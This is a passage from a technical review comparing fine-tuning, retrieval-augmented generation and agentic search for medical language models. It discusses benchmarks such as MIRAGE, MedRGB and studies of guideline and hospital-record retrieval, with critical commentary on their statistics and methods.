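Most medical models still had no clear advantage in a test of HIV care. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) tested three medical and seven general models on 63 open-ended questions. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 5 against expert-checked references. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 4.49 for knowledge and 4.03 for reasoning. MedGemma 27B came third, with 4.38 and 3.87. The other two medical models, Meditron 3 and Med42, each scored 3.90 for knowledge, well below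 the 4.21 scored by Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size.

Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues warn that this does not show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differ in generation, scale of training and overall ability. Med42 also scored zero on several questions because it left them unanswered, and those zeros are little evidence of what it knows about medicine. Medical training did help in a fairer comparison between two models from the same family. MedGemma scored 0.44 points higher than Gemma 3 27B for knowledge and 0.36 higher for reasoning. Some of that lead may come from familiarity, because many of the HIV questions came from US licensing examination material and MedGemma had trained on similar questions.

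The same paper nevertheless concludes that current medical fine-tuning relies too much on adding static knowledge and should teach clinical reasoning instead. That may be right, but the comparison between different models is weak evidence for it.

### Old and new cancer guidance in one exercise

Huang and colleagues, whose cancer-staging test SEER-Bench appeared earlier, examined whether the form of the training examples matters when their content stays the same. Each example starts from a current recommendation in the NCCN guidelines. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B, the model they wanted to update, whether the recommendation was correct. If its answer was no, they prompted it for an alternative recommendation and an explanation of the clinical difference. The "old" answer is therefore the model's own mistake. This aims the training at real gaps, but some of the corrected errors may have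 nothing to do with outdated guidance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro turned this material into patient cases in four examination formats:

- **Short answer:** the model states the current recommendation and explains why it applies.
- **Fill in the blank:** the model supplies a missing drug, threshold or decision.
- **Multiple select:** the model picks every correct option for one patient.
- **Extended matching:** several related patients share one list of options, and the model matches each patient to the right one.

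The model answers contained both the current recommendation and the rejected one, with reasons. Each format had 2,530 training items, and the researchers used the same LoRA settings for all four. Clinical reviewers checked a 10% sample of the items after each round of writing, and 94.8% of the final sample passed.

A successful update has to change some answers and keep others the same. Under the latest lung cancer guideline, a patient with an untreated metastatic tumour and a HER2 mutation may start treatment with zongertinib, which was not an option before. The liver cancer guideline now defines the high-risk population differently, but a high-risk patient with a clear ultrasound and a normal blood test should still return in six months. Extended matching makes the model distinguish between cases where the answer has changed and cases where it has not, within a single exercise.

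Huang and colleagues compared the four formats with two retrieval methods and two editing methods. Base RAG adds the top three passages to the prompt, and CARE compresses the retrieved text first. AlphaEdit changes weights in five layers. RECIPE, which they also class as editing, leaves the weights alone and adds a few learned tokens for a relevant fact to the prompt. HealthBench Professional, in the last column, consists of real conversations with clinicians and shows whether an update damaged broader medical ability.

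| Qwen3-4B with | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Multiple select | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Base RAG | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| CARE | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
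| AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

RECIPE came within a point of extended matching on the stage itself, but its reasoning was worse than the original model's and its HealthBench score fell by more than half. One would expect these results from a method that attaches answers to cues without improving the reasoning behind them.

One kidney cancer case shows a similar weakness in fill-in-the-blank training. The tumour was 9 cm wide and had grown into the kidney's main vein, which makes it stage III. The model trained this way mentioned the vein but treated it as secondary and chose stage II from the size alone. The models trained on the other three formats chose the correct stage.

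Extended matching has an advantage because each item contains 2.72 patients on average. When Huang and colleagues gave the other formats as many patient cases in total, the best of them reached 63.4%, using more than two and a half times as much training text. Grouping unrelated patients in the matching exercises lowered the score to 62.5%, so grouping related cases seems to help. Extended matching led ordinary short answers by only 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.9). It also came first with Llama 3.1 8B and with Qwen models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

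It is less certain that the model learned new rules. Extended matching raised accuracy by 7.9 points on cases whose staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions, and by 6.3 points on cases whose rules had changed less often. Much of the improvement could therefore come from practice at reasoning about cancer cases. Training another copy of the model on recommendations that had not changed would help separate the two effects.

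The retrieval results don't show whether training or search works better either. A 4-billion-parameter model had to apply whatever three passages the search returned, and the researchers did not test it with the correct passage supplied. The HealthBench score may have dropped only because the search added irrelevant passages to conversations unrelated to cancer guidelines.

### Which remedy suits which task

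*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies. Seven mainly used fine-tuning, 17 used retrieval, and 11 used hybrid systems that combined several methods.

Fine-tuning did best on narrow tasks with labelled examples. One small model learned to flag new strokes in Japanese radiology reports with a sensitivity of 0.918, taking about a tenth of a second per patient. In another study, GPT-4o was trained on just 20 heart tracings and then detected weak pumping of the heart with 79.9% accuracy, which was better than the average clinician but worse than a specialised neural network (89.1%). In tasks like these, the model has to learn which label goes with which input, and the correct labels seldom change.

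Retrieval worked best when the answer lay in a narrow, trusted set of documents. Retrieval from a European guideline on acute heart disease raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1% and DeepSeek R1's from 78.9% to 94.7%. In one study, however, models built for long reasoning gained little or nothing from retrieval, and in the HIV benchmark, adding guideline excerpts slightly lowered MedGemma's scores.

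Hybrid systems scored highest on complex tasks, such as those that combine scans, notes and guidelines, but some of those results were worse on other groups of patients. One system distinguished stroke from other conditions in 99.0% of cases at its own hospital, but in only 95.5% and 79.1% of cases in two other patient groups.

Patel and colleagues judged 25 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. The three groups of studies also dealt with different tasks, so the review shows where researchers have used each method successfully but seldom how two methods compare on the same task. Its advice is a sensible starting point for a hospital's own tests.

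### What to train and what to look up

Training is worthwhile when it teaches a skill that will stay useful as medical facts change. Reinforcement learning raised MedGemma 27B's accuracy from 86.3% to 93.6% on questions about synthetic patient records, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report*. The prompt contained the record, so the training mainly improved how the model found and combined information. The same approach could teach a model to write reports in a hospital's style, or to keep every condition attached to a recommendation when it summarises a guideline, which even strong models often fail to do.

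Training is less suited to facts that change over time. Huang and colleagues count four to six versions of the NCCN's lung cancer guideline a year. With their method, each version could require another search for the model's mistakes, new training cases, another review by clinicians and another check for forgetting. Retrieval only requires replacing a document. The two remedies can be combined, but Huang and colleagues did not test an updated model with the current guideline in its prompt.

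## Searching the general medical literature: the MIRAGE benchmark

Much of the early case for retrieval in medicine came from *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, February 2024). The paper introduced MIRAGE, a large set of medical questions, and MedRAG, a toolkit for testing models, corpora and retrievers on them. The strongest model in the study was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the results are still useful for showing which kinds of question benefit from a search.

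### Questions, documents and retrievers

MIRAGE contains 7,663 questions from five existing datasets. Three consist of examination questions: MedQA (1,273), MedMCQA (4,183), which comes from Indian entrance examinations, and six medical and biological subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test (1,089). The other two, PubMedQA (500) and BioASQ (618), contain yes-or-no questions about research findings, and PubMedQA also allows "maybe" as an answer.

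The research questions originally came with the relevant text. Xiong and colleagues removed that text, so a system had to find it. They also kept the answer options out of the search query, because a doctor's question doesn't normally come with a list of possible answers.

The corpora were 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, 9,330 articles from the clinical reference work StatPearls, 18 textbooks, Wikipedia, and MedCorp, which combines all four. The retrievers were BM25 and three embedding models, including MedCPT, which was trained on 255 million clicks from PubMed's search logs.

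Xiong and colleagues count 41 combinations. These appear to be GPT-3.5 with five corpora and six ways of ranking passages (30), five other models with one retrieval setup each (5), and all six models without retrieval (6). All the models were asked to reason step by step before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. With retrieval, they first received 32 passages.

### Which models and questions gained

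The study's main result is a relative gain of up to 18% over chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-3.5 had the largest gain, rising from 60.7% to 71.6%. Mixtral, an open model, gained 13%, GPT-4 gained 9%, and the medical model PMC-LLaMA gained only 1%. The table shows average scores for each of the two kinds of question, with each dataset weighted equally.

| Model | Examinations: alone | Examinations: with retrieval | Research: alone | Research: with retrieval |
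|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 78.9% | 62.0% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 66.7% | 55.1% | 78.8% |
| Mixtral | 64.8% | 64.1% | 56.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 62.2% |
| Meditron 70B (medical) | 54.5% | 55.9% | 60.9% | 66.6% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 47.7% | 47.8% | 59.5% | 60.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the research questions, which make up only 15% of MIRAGE but count for 40% of the average score. If every question counts equally, GPT-3.5's gain shrinks from 10.9 points to 5.5, and GPT-4's from 6.5 points to 0.4.

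The research questions were also unusually well suited to retrieval. Their supporting text was in PubMed, and for PubMedQA the search ranked the right abstract first 79.6% of the time. GPT-3.5 then mostly had to read the abstract the question was written from. A single abstract rarely answers a clinical question so directly.

### Models that already know the answers

A gain for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about newer models, because retrieval can only correct answers that would otherwise be wrong. It can also spoil right ones. If *a* is a model's accuracy without documents, *f* the share of its wrong answers that retrieval fixes and *s* the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils, then

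$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,f - a\,s$$

Suppose retrieval fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 65%, GPT-3.5's level on MedQA, gains about 4 points. A model that starts at 96%, the level of the leading models in 2026, loses about 4. For that model to break even, retrieval would have to fix wrong answers at 24 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Stronger models are probably harder to mislead, which would reduce the loss, but a model at 96% cannot gain more than 4 points.

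MIRAGE therefore shows that documents can supply knowledge GPT-3.5 lacked. Most of its questions test well-established knowledge, so it doesn't show that search is useless for newer models. Search greatly helped GPT-5.6 Luna with facts that had changed after its training.

### The choice of corpus and the number of passages

Xiong and colleagues compared the corpora using GPT-3.5. In the table, the system always merges the rankings of all four retrievers.

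| Corpus | MedQA | PubMedQA | Average of all five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 36.0% | 60.7% |
| PubMed | 64.7% | 67.2% | 69.7% |
| StatPearls | 65.1% | 30.6% | 56.6% |
| Textbooks | 66.1% | 30.4% | 57.7% |
| Wikipedia | 65.0% | 31.0% | 59.1% |
| MedCorp (all four) | 66.6% | 67.4% | 71.6% |

Textbooks helped a little with examination questions, but GPT-3.5 did worse on PubMedQA with them than with no documents. Irrelevant passages may have led it to answer "maybe" more often. The combined corpus was the safest choice for a mixture of questions.

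The best number of passages also depended on the task. On the examination sets, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages, up to 32, but a handful could be worse than none. On PubMedQA, a single passage was enough, and adding more lowered the score. GPT-3.5 was more accurate when the right passage was near the beginning or end of the list than when it was in the middle.

### Merging several rankings

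BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so a system can't sensibly add them together. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in each ranking. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, gave the formula:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{c+r_i(d)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>*(*d*) is the rank of passage *d* in ranking *i*, and *c* is a constant, which they set to 60. The metformin example from the start of this reference has two rankings of three passages:

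| Passage | Rank by embedding | Rank by BM25 | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yearly kidney tests on metformin | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227 |
| B: no new treatment at an eGFR of 30 to 45 | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.03227 |
| C: nausea after starting metformin | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.03226 |

A and B tie for first place. If the prompt has room for two passages, it now includes B, which contains the answer but was ranked last by the embedding search. C scores slightly lower because a first and a third place are together worth slightly more than two second places. With *c* set to 0, the difference would be large (1.33 against 1.00). A larger *c* limits the damage when one retriever puts an unsuitable passage first. Cormack and colleagues found that 60 worked well but that the exact value was not critical.

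In MIRAGE, merging all four retrievers over MedCorp gave GPT-3.5 an average accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 70.1% for the best single retriever. Including a poor retriever can still lower accuracy. On Wikipedia, merging only BM25 and MedCPT worked better than merging all four.

### Follow-up questions

A single search often fails when a question requires several steps. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced i-MedRAG to deal with this. The model writes one or more follow-up questions, and a conventional RAG system answers them from the documents. The model receives these answers before it writes the next round of questions. After a fixed number of rounds, it answers the original question.

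One MedQA question describes a man with bladder cancer who develops ringing in the ear and hearing loss a week after chemotherapy. It asks how the drug attacks the cancer but does not name the drug. With a single search, GPT-3.5 found nothing useful and gave no answer. With i-MedRAG, it went through four rounds:

1. It asked how the chemotherapy drug for this cancer works, and the documents did not say.
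2. It asked about the side effects of such drugs, and the answer did not mention hearing.
3. It asked which of the drugs can damage hearing, and the answer was cisplatin.
4. It asked how cisplatin works and learned that it cross-links DNA, which was the correct option.

On MedQA as a whole, GPT-3.5 scored 65.0% without documents, 66.6% with one search and 69.7% with follow-up questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7%, 66.5% and 73.6%, although the paper's text gives the last figure as 75.0%. On the simpler MMLU questions, follow-up questions improved each model's score by less than half a point over a single search. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of follow-up questions.

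### Retrieval over knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "cisplatin treats bladder cancer", "cisplatin can cause hearing loss" and "cisplatin cross-links DNA". A system could start from the cancer and the hearing loss, follow their links to cisplatin, and then follow the third link to the answer, that cisplatin cross-links DNA. According to *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026), such systems may retrieve single facts, paths, larger parts of the graph or summaries.

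In *Medical Graph RAG* (2024), a language model builds the graph from a user's documents, and the system links it to medical papers and dictionary definitions. The paper reports that this system outperformed other retrieval methods and extensively fine-tuned medical models on a range of medical question sets. *Self-MedRAG* (2026) notes that a graph takes extra work to build, index and maintain. A mistake in building the graph can also cause repeated errors, because the system will keep retrieving the wrong link as fact.

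### Agentic search

i-MedRAG runs a fixed number of rounds, whereas in agentic search the model also decides when to stop. The prompt in *FaithMed* (2026), for example, tells the model to search or answer at each turn. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes how developers now train models to search well instead of writing a strategy for them.

Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, tested a multi-step system with 25 models on 104 radiology questions. The system searches Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed reference site, separately for each answer option and rewrites searches that return too little. It then compiles a report of the evidence for and against each option. The models' average accuracy was 67% without documents, 69% with conventional RAG and 75% with the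 report.

| Model | No documents | Conventional RAG | Multi-step report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 37% | 46% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 59% | 71% |
| Mistral Large | 72% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 80% | 88% |

DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, gained ten points, although Wind and colleagues conclude that very large models barely benefited. GPT-5's improvement was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 104 questions.

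The models in the table did not run the searches. GPT-4o mini helped write the report, so a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B may have gained partly from a stronger model's analysis. The system also had the answer options when it searched, which MIRAGE did not allow. A radiologist judged the retrieved material fully relevant for only 48 questions. Average accuracy rose by 13 points on those questions and, going by the published averages, by about 4 points on the rest. Agentic search gave mixed results on revised guidelines, as described earlier.

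### MRAG: more tasks and a second language

*MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) goes beyond multiple-choice questions in English. Its benchmark has 14,816 test items from 13 datasets in English and Chinese. In some, a model must extract relations between drugs and diseases from a text, or predict such relations. Others require a written answer, including 1,253 questions from users of a Chinese medical consultation site. Another 1,200 questions cover traditional Chinese medicine.

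On the same five English datasets as MIRAGE, retrieval raised GPT-4o's average from 80.2% to 85.2% and GPT-3.5's from 62.0% to 71.7%. Most of GPT-4o's gain again came from PubMedQA. Some of the scores without retrieval look too low. Li and Zhu report 54.1% on MedQA for Llama 3 70B, while another benchmark, MedRGB, reports 82.9%. Different versions or prompts may explain the gap, but an artificially low starting score would make retrieval look more useful than it is.

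GPT-4 compared pairs of written answers. It rated those written with retrieval as more useful and better reasoned, but it rated GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5's answers as less readable with retrieval. The paper's text also reports an improvement in medical knowledge, but its table shows a large fall on that measure for both models.

### MedRGB: noise, missing evidence and misinformation

In *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a search goes wrong. They presented their benchmark as *MedRGB* at a conference workshop in January 2026. It uses the 3,480 MIRAGE questions that don't come from MedMCQA.

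To test the effect of noise and missing evidence, Ngo and colleagues mixed in documents retrieved for other questions and let the models answer "insufficient information". GPT-4o mini answered 82.9% of the BioASQ questions correctly without documents. When all five documents were irrelevant, it scored 9.4% and chose "insufficient information" for 90.0% of the questions, although the instructions allowed it to use its own knowledge if certain. With one relevant document among the five, accuracy rose to 60.8%. Most of the questions the model declined were ones it had answered correctly without documents, though declining is still safer than guessing.

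In another test, the models first answered smaller questions about the documents. One question concerned an emaciated 17-year-old gymnast whose periods had stopped. A model received two documents, one about obesity and one about thyroid failure, and chose an underactive thyroid. Both documents related to missed periods, but neither fitted the patient.

For the misinformation test, GPT-4o made small edits to documents so that they supported a false answer to one of these smaller questions. When all five documents were false, the three models tested flagged only 8% to 29% of them. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on BioASQ was 70.6% with five false documents and 85.3% with five true ones. On MedQA it was 71.4% in both cases, probably because the altered facts often had little bearing on the main question.

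### What researchers measure

Few studies test retrieval this thoroughly. A 2026 review by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, examined 157 studies of medical RAG published between January 2024 and May 2026.

| What the studies did | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Tested only offline, outside clinical work | 140 of 157 |
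| Evaluated the retrieved material separately | 47 of 157 |
| Formally assessed safety | 45 of 157 |
| Tested how the system handles conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 |
| Followed a system in real use | 3 of 157 |
| Checked the quality of the graph | 6 of 27 graph-based studies |

The second row matters most for interpreting reported gains. If researchers score only the final answers, they can't tell whether an improvement came from better documents, a different prompt or the model's own knowledge. They also can't tell whether a wrong answer calls for a better retriever or a better model.

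Human judgement was more common, but only 26 of the 94 studies that used it reported how much the judges agreed. Another 41 studies used a language model as a judge, and 15 of them took steps against its biases. Evaluation in the field as a whole may be worse, because Zhao and colleagues searched for terms such as "evaluation" and "benchmarking" and left out any study that did not evaluate its system.

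## Searching a small, chosen collection: specialty guidelines and hospital records

Much of the difficulty in searching the wider literature is finding the right document. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 answered 67.8% of a set of questions correctly on its own, 75.2% when given the top three PubMed abstracts, and over 90% when given the correct abstract. A hospital department often has an easier task, because it wants an answer from one guideline or one patient's record and has good reason to think the answer is there.

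### The same models with and without one guideline

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about the 156-page German guideline on oral cavity cancer. Each model answered both with and without access to the text, which separates the effect of retrieval from differences between models. Of the questions, 22 were about facts, 17 were about the strength of a recommendation, and the rest were about clinical decisions or patient cases.

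The system split the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens, ranked them with both BM25 and embeddings, and merged the two rankings with reciprocal rank fusion. A reranker, a model that processes the question and a passage together, then reordered the top 20. This is slower than comparing embeddings but usually more accurate. The top five passages went into the prompt.

Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers taken from the guideline. It also flagged hallucinations, meaning invented specifics or claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

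| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with guideline | Hallucinations alone | Hallucinations with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |

On average, accuracy rose by 0.64 points and the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. The answers also became shorter, from 484 words to 264.

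Three surgeons who graded the same answers found almost the same gain, 0.61 points. However, they could tell which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, even after a program had removed the citations, so their expectations may have influenced their scores. Claude may have recognised those answers too. According to the search logs, which don't depend on anyone's judgement, the right section was among the five passages 92% of the time.

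The starting rate of 42% is less certain than the fall. The prompt asked every model to give recommendation grades where possible, and a model without the guideline can only recall or guess them. In an earlier round, surgeons flagged hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's unaided answers, whereas Claude flagged them in 36%. Vollmer and colleagues do not consider the two figures directly comparable.

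They also conclude that the accuracy gains were concentrated in the weaker models, since the gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant. But in their follow-up, with 25 further questions about the same guideline, both models gained significantly, and DeepSeek's gain of 1.24 points was as large as Mistral's. Even strong models can evidently lack the details of a specialty guideline. A smaller test on a second guideline, about jaw damage caused by certain bone drugs, gave an average gain of 1.07 points.

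Search raised DeepSeek's score from 4.08 to 4.44. When the researchers gave it the correct section directly, it scored 4.96 with no hallucinations, so search achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The search usually found the right section, so some of the shortfall probably comes from passages that held only part of the answer, or from irrelevant passages retrieved with them. Some subjects stayed hard even with the guideline. In the earlier round, every system scored below 3 on reconstructing the mouth after surgery, including a version of ChatGPT with the guideline uploaded, though only a few questions covered that subject.

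### Strokes, narrowed arteries and hepatitis C

*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) used two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and one on narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist graded answers to 85 questions without knowing which model had written each answer.

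| Model | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini without retrieval | 20.0% | 47.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o mini with retrieval | 57.6% | 27.1% | 15.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B with retrieval | 56.6% | 25.9% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with retrieval | 64.7% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval | 70.6% | 18.8% | 10.6% |

The four systems with retrieval gave 50 wrong answers in total, and Vach and colleagues traced 40 of these to the search. Some passages came from tables that had become unreadable, and some answers were spread over several parts of the guideline. The search also confused two treatments for a narrowed carotid artery, surgery to clear it and a stent to hold it open. Only eight errors came from misreading adequate passages, such as getting the age limit for an operation wrong.

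In a separate test of the search step, BM25, a keyword search method, put the right passage in the top five for 82.0% of questions, compared with 74.7% for the embedding model used in the main test. The difference was not statistically significant. A language model wrote each test question from the passage the search was meant to find, so question and passage probably shared words, which favours keyword search.

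The gains were even larger in *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation* (Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4 Turbo on the European hepatitis C guideline. Experts rated 36.6% of its answers fully accurate without retrieval, 81.7% with one retrieved passage and 91.7% with ten. Fine-tuning the model on the guideline reached 71.7%. This test had only 15 questions. But in a test on 25 simulated patients, retrieving ten passages also raised the share of correct drug choices from 24% to 76%.

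None of these studies tested the same questions with both a small and a large collection, so they don't isolate the benefit of a small one. Their questions are also about what a particular document recommends, which puts a model without that document at a disadvantage. Retrieval from a narrow collection doesn't always improve accuracy, either. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study on preventing heart infections with antibiotics in which retrieval made two of three models less accurate and left the third about the same.

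### Getting a guideline ready for search

Guidelines usually come as PDFs laid out for human readers. Before a system can search one, software has to extract the text, remove page headers and other remnants of the layout, and split what remains into passages.

Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, tested how much the splitting matters. They built four systems that differed only in this step and asked each 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery. All four used Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is now outdated.

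- Splitting at a fixed length cut off timing and safety conditions, and 13% of answers were fully accurate.
- Grouping sentences by topic separated exceptions from the advice they limited (30%).
- Breaking the text into single statements scattered the parts of an instruction (33%).
- An adaptive method added sentences to a passage until the topic changed or the passage reached about 500 words (50%).

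The adaptive method also gave each passage a short descriptive heading, and its passages could be longer than the fixed ones. Either difference could explain part of its lead. The general finding is still plausible, and *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* reports a similar result from a small test on an anaesthesia textbook. The search found the evidence for all ten questions when the text was split by meaning, and for eight when it was split by length.

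Tables need separate treatment. In a table of drug interactions, a cell may contain only a symbol or a colour, whose meaning depends on the row and column headings. Plain text extraction can turn the table into a list of drug names without showing which pairs are dangerous. Giuffrè and colleagues converted such tables into text lists by hand. Each entry should make sense alone, as in "Do not combine atorvastatin with glecaprevir/pibrentasvir."

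Flowcharts are harder because their arrows carry the conditions. *A multi-query, multimodal, receiver-augmented solution to extract contemporary cardiology guideline information* used a vision model to describe each flowchart in words. It searched the descriptions but kept links to the original images so a doctor could check them. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* put the complete treatment flowchart for blood cancers in the prompt instead of splitting it, and had the model record each step it followed. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items* gave the model the original PDF alongside the extracted text.

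### A split that loses an exclusion

Suppose a doctor asks, "Can a patient with hepatitis C and decompensated cirrhosis take glecaprevir/pibrentasvir?" Decompensated cirrhosis means the liver is too scarred to do its work. The guideline contains the answer, but splitting the guideline into fixed-length passages has separated the answer from the text just before it. The prompt has room for two passages.

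| Passage | Terms shared with the question | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| A: "For previously untreated hepatitis C, give glecaprevir/pibrentasvir for eight weeks, including to patients with cirrhosis. The tablets work best with food." | The disease, the drug, cirrhosis | Yes |
| B: "Do not use this regimen in moderate or severe hepatic impairment." | None | No |
| C: "Offer patients with hepatitis C and cirrhosis an ultrasound every six months to look for liver cancer." | The disease, cirrhosis | Yes |

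The passages are invented, but the drug's real prescribing information has the same exclusion, because the drug can cause liver failure in such patients. Keyword search can't find B. An embedding would reflect the link between hepatic impairment and cirrhosis, but A and C would probably still rank higher, since B doesn't name the drug or the disease.

This failure is worse than the one in the earlier metformin example, where the retrieved passages did not contain an answer. Here, passage A seems to answer the question completely, so a model that follows it will say yes and cite a real recommendation.

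Many systems repeat the end of one passage at the start of the next, but a one-sentence overlap would add only the advice about food to B. As with metformin, copying the heading into B would make B much easier to find. The safest solution is to keep the recommendation and its exclusions in one passage, even if that makes the passage unusually long.

### Teaching a search model the language of a hospital

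Public models and most embedding models have not been trained on a hospital's own records. Clinical notes are full of local abbreviations and half-sentences. In *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) adapted an embedding model to German records from University Hospital Essen.

They took 400,000 documents from about 164,000 patients, with equal numbers of discharge letters, radiology reports, pathology reports and operation reports. Software split the documents into about 3.2 million passages of up to 450 characters, and a language model wrote five question-answer pairs for each passage. About 11 million pairs remained after filtering. They used 8.8 million for training and the rest for testing.

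Training brings each question's embedding closer to that of its own passage and moves it away from the others in the same batch of 1,024. The standard loss for this is

$$\text{loss}=-\ln\frac{e^{s\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p}_j)}}$$

where **q** is the question's embedding, **p** is that of its own passage, the sum runs over every passage in the batch, and *s* is a constant that magnifies differences. The loss approaches zero as the right passage stands out from the rest. A vague question such as "What is the diagnosis?" fits many passages, but the formula treats all except one as wrong.

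A physician checked 200 of the pairs and found 24% faulty, mostly because the passage did not contain the answer. Training still improved the model's search through 173,933 passages from many patients. Its mean average precision, which is higher when relevant passages rank near the top, rose from 0.14 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The effect on the final answers was small. When the system could search many patients' documents, a measure of similarity to the reference answers rose from 0.756 to 0.769. When a filter limited the search to the right patient, it rose from 0.778 to 0.781, but Arzideh and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. A patient typically had fewer than 30 passages in this test, so the original model already found most of the passages needed for the answer.

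Similarity scores are also a poor guide to safety, because an answer that says "left" instead of "right", or that drops the "no" from "no evidence of cancer", can score almost as well as the correct one. For a hospital that searches one short record at a time, the patient filter probably matters more than a specially trained embedding model.

### Search or the whole record

The alternative to searching a record is to put as much of it as possible into the prompt. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers, physicians checked them, and the researchers tested nine models.

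When the most recent notes filled the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 included 78% of the facts in the reference answers and GPT-5.4 included 72%. Embedding search produced answers at least as complete as the long prompt did across the models, while processing 69% fewer tokens. At Claude Opus 4.7's price, embedding search would cut the cost of running the benchmark by about 86%.

For a patient with a kidney infection, Claude with the long prompt confused separate hospital stays and missed the laboratory report on an earlier infection. With search, it found the bacterium and the antibiotics that worked against it. Claude's performance with the long prompt also dropped when the evidence lay more than 180,000 tokens back in the record, but its performance with search did not drop significantly.

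Questions that required evidence from several hospital stays remained hard for both methods. Agentic search lost the most on them, though it could search only by keyword.

The models seldom invented anything, and in a sample of answers, the record supported 99.2% of the stated facts. Their errors were mostly omissions, which a doctor can't notice without reading the record. The completeness figures are probably somewhat too low, because many questions had several acceptable answers. When Cahoon and colleagues scored a subset of the questions against the best-fitting valid answer, completeness rose by 12 percentage points on average.

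Not all comparisons favour simple search. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reported better results for retrieval than for full records. But Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, found that answers agreed with oncologists' 71.5% of the time with a single search and 75.8% with the full record. They asked 469 questions about 100 Munich patients with myeloma, a blood cancer that often requires years of treatment. The hardest questions asked whether a patient met a set of criteria, such as those for a particular therapy.

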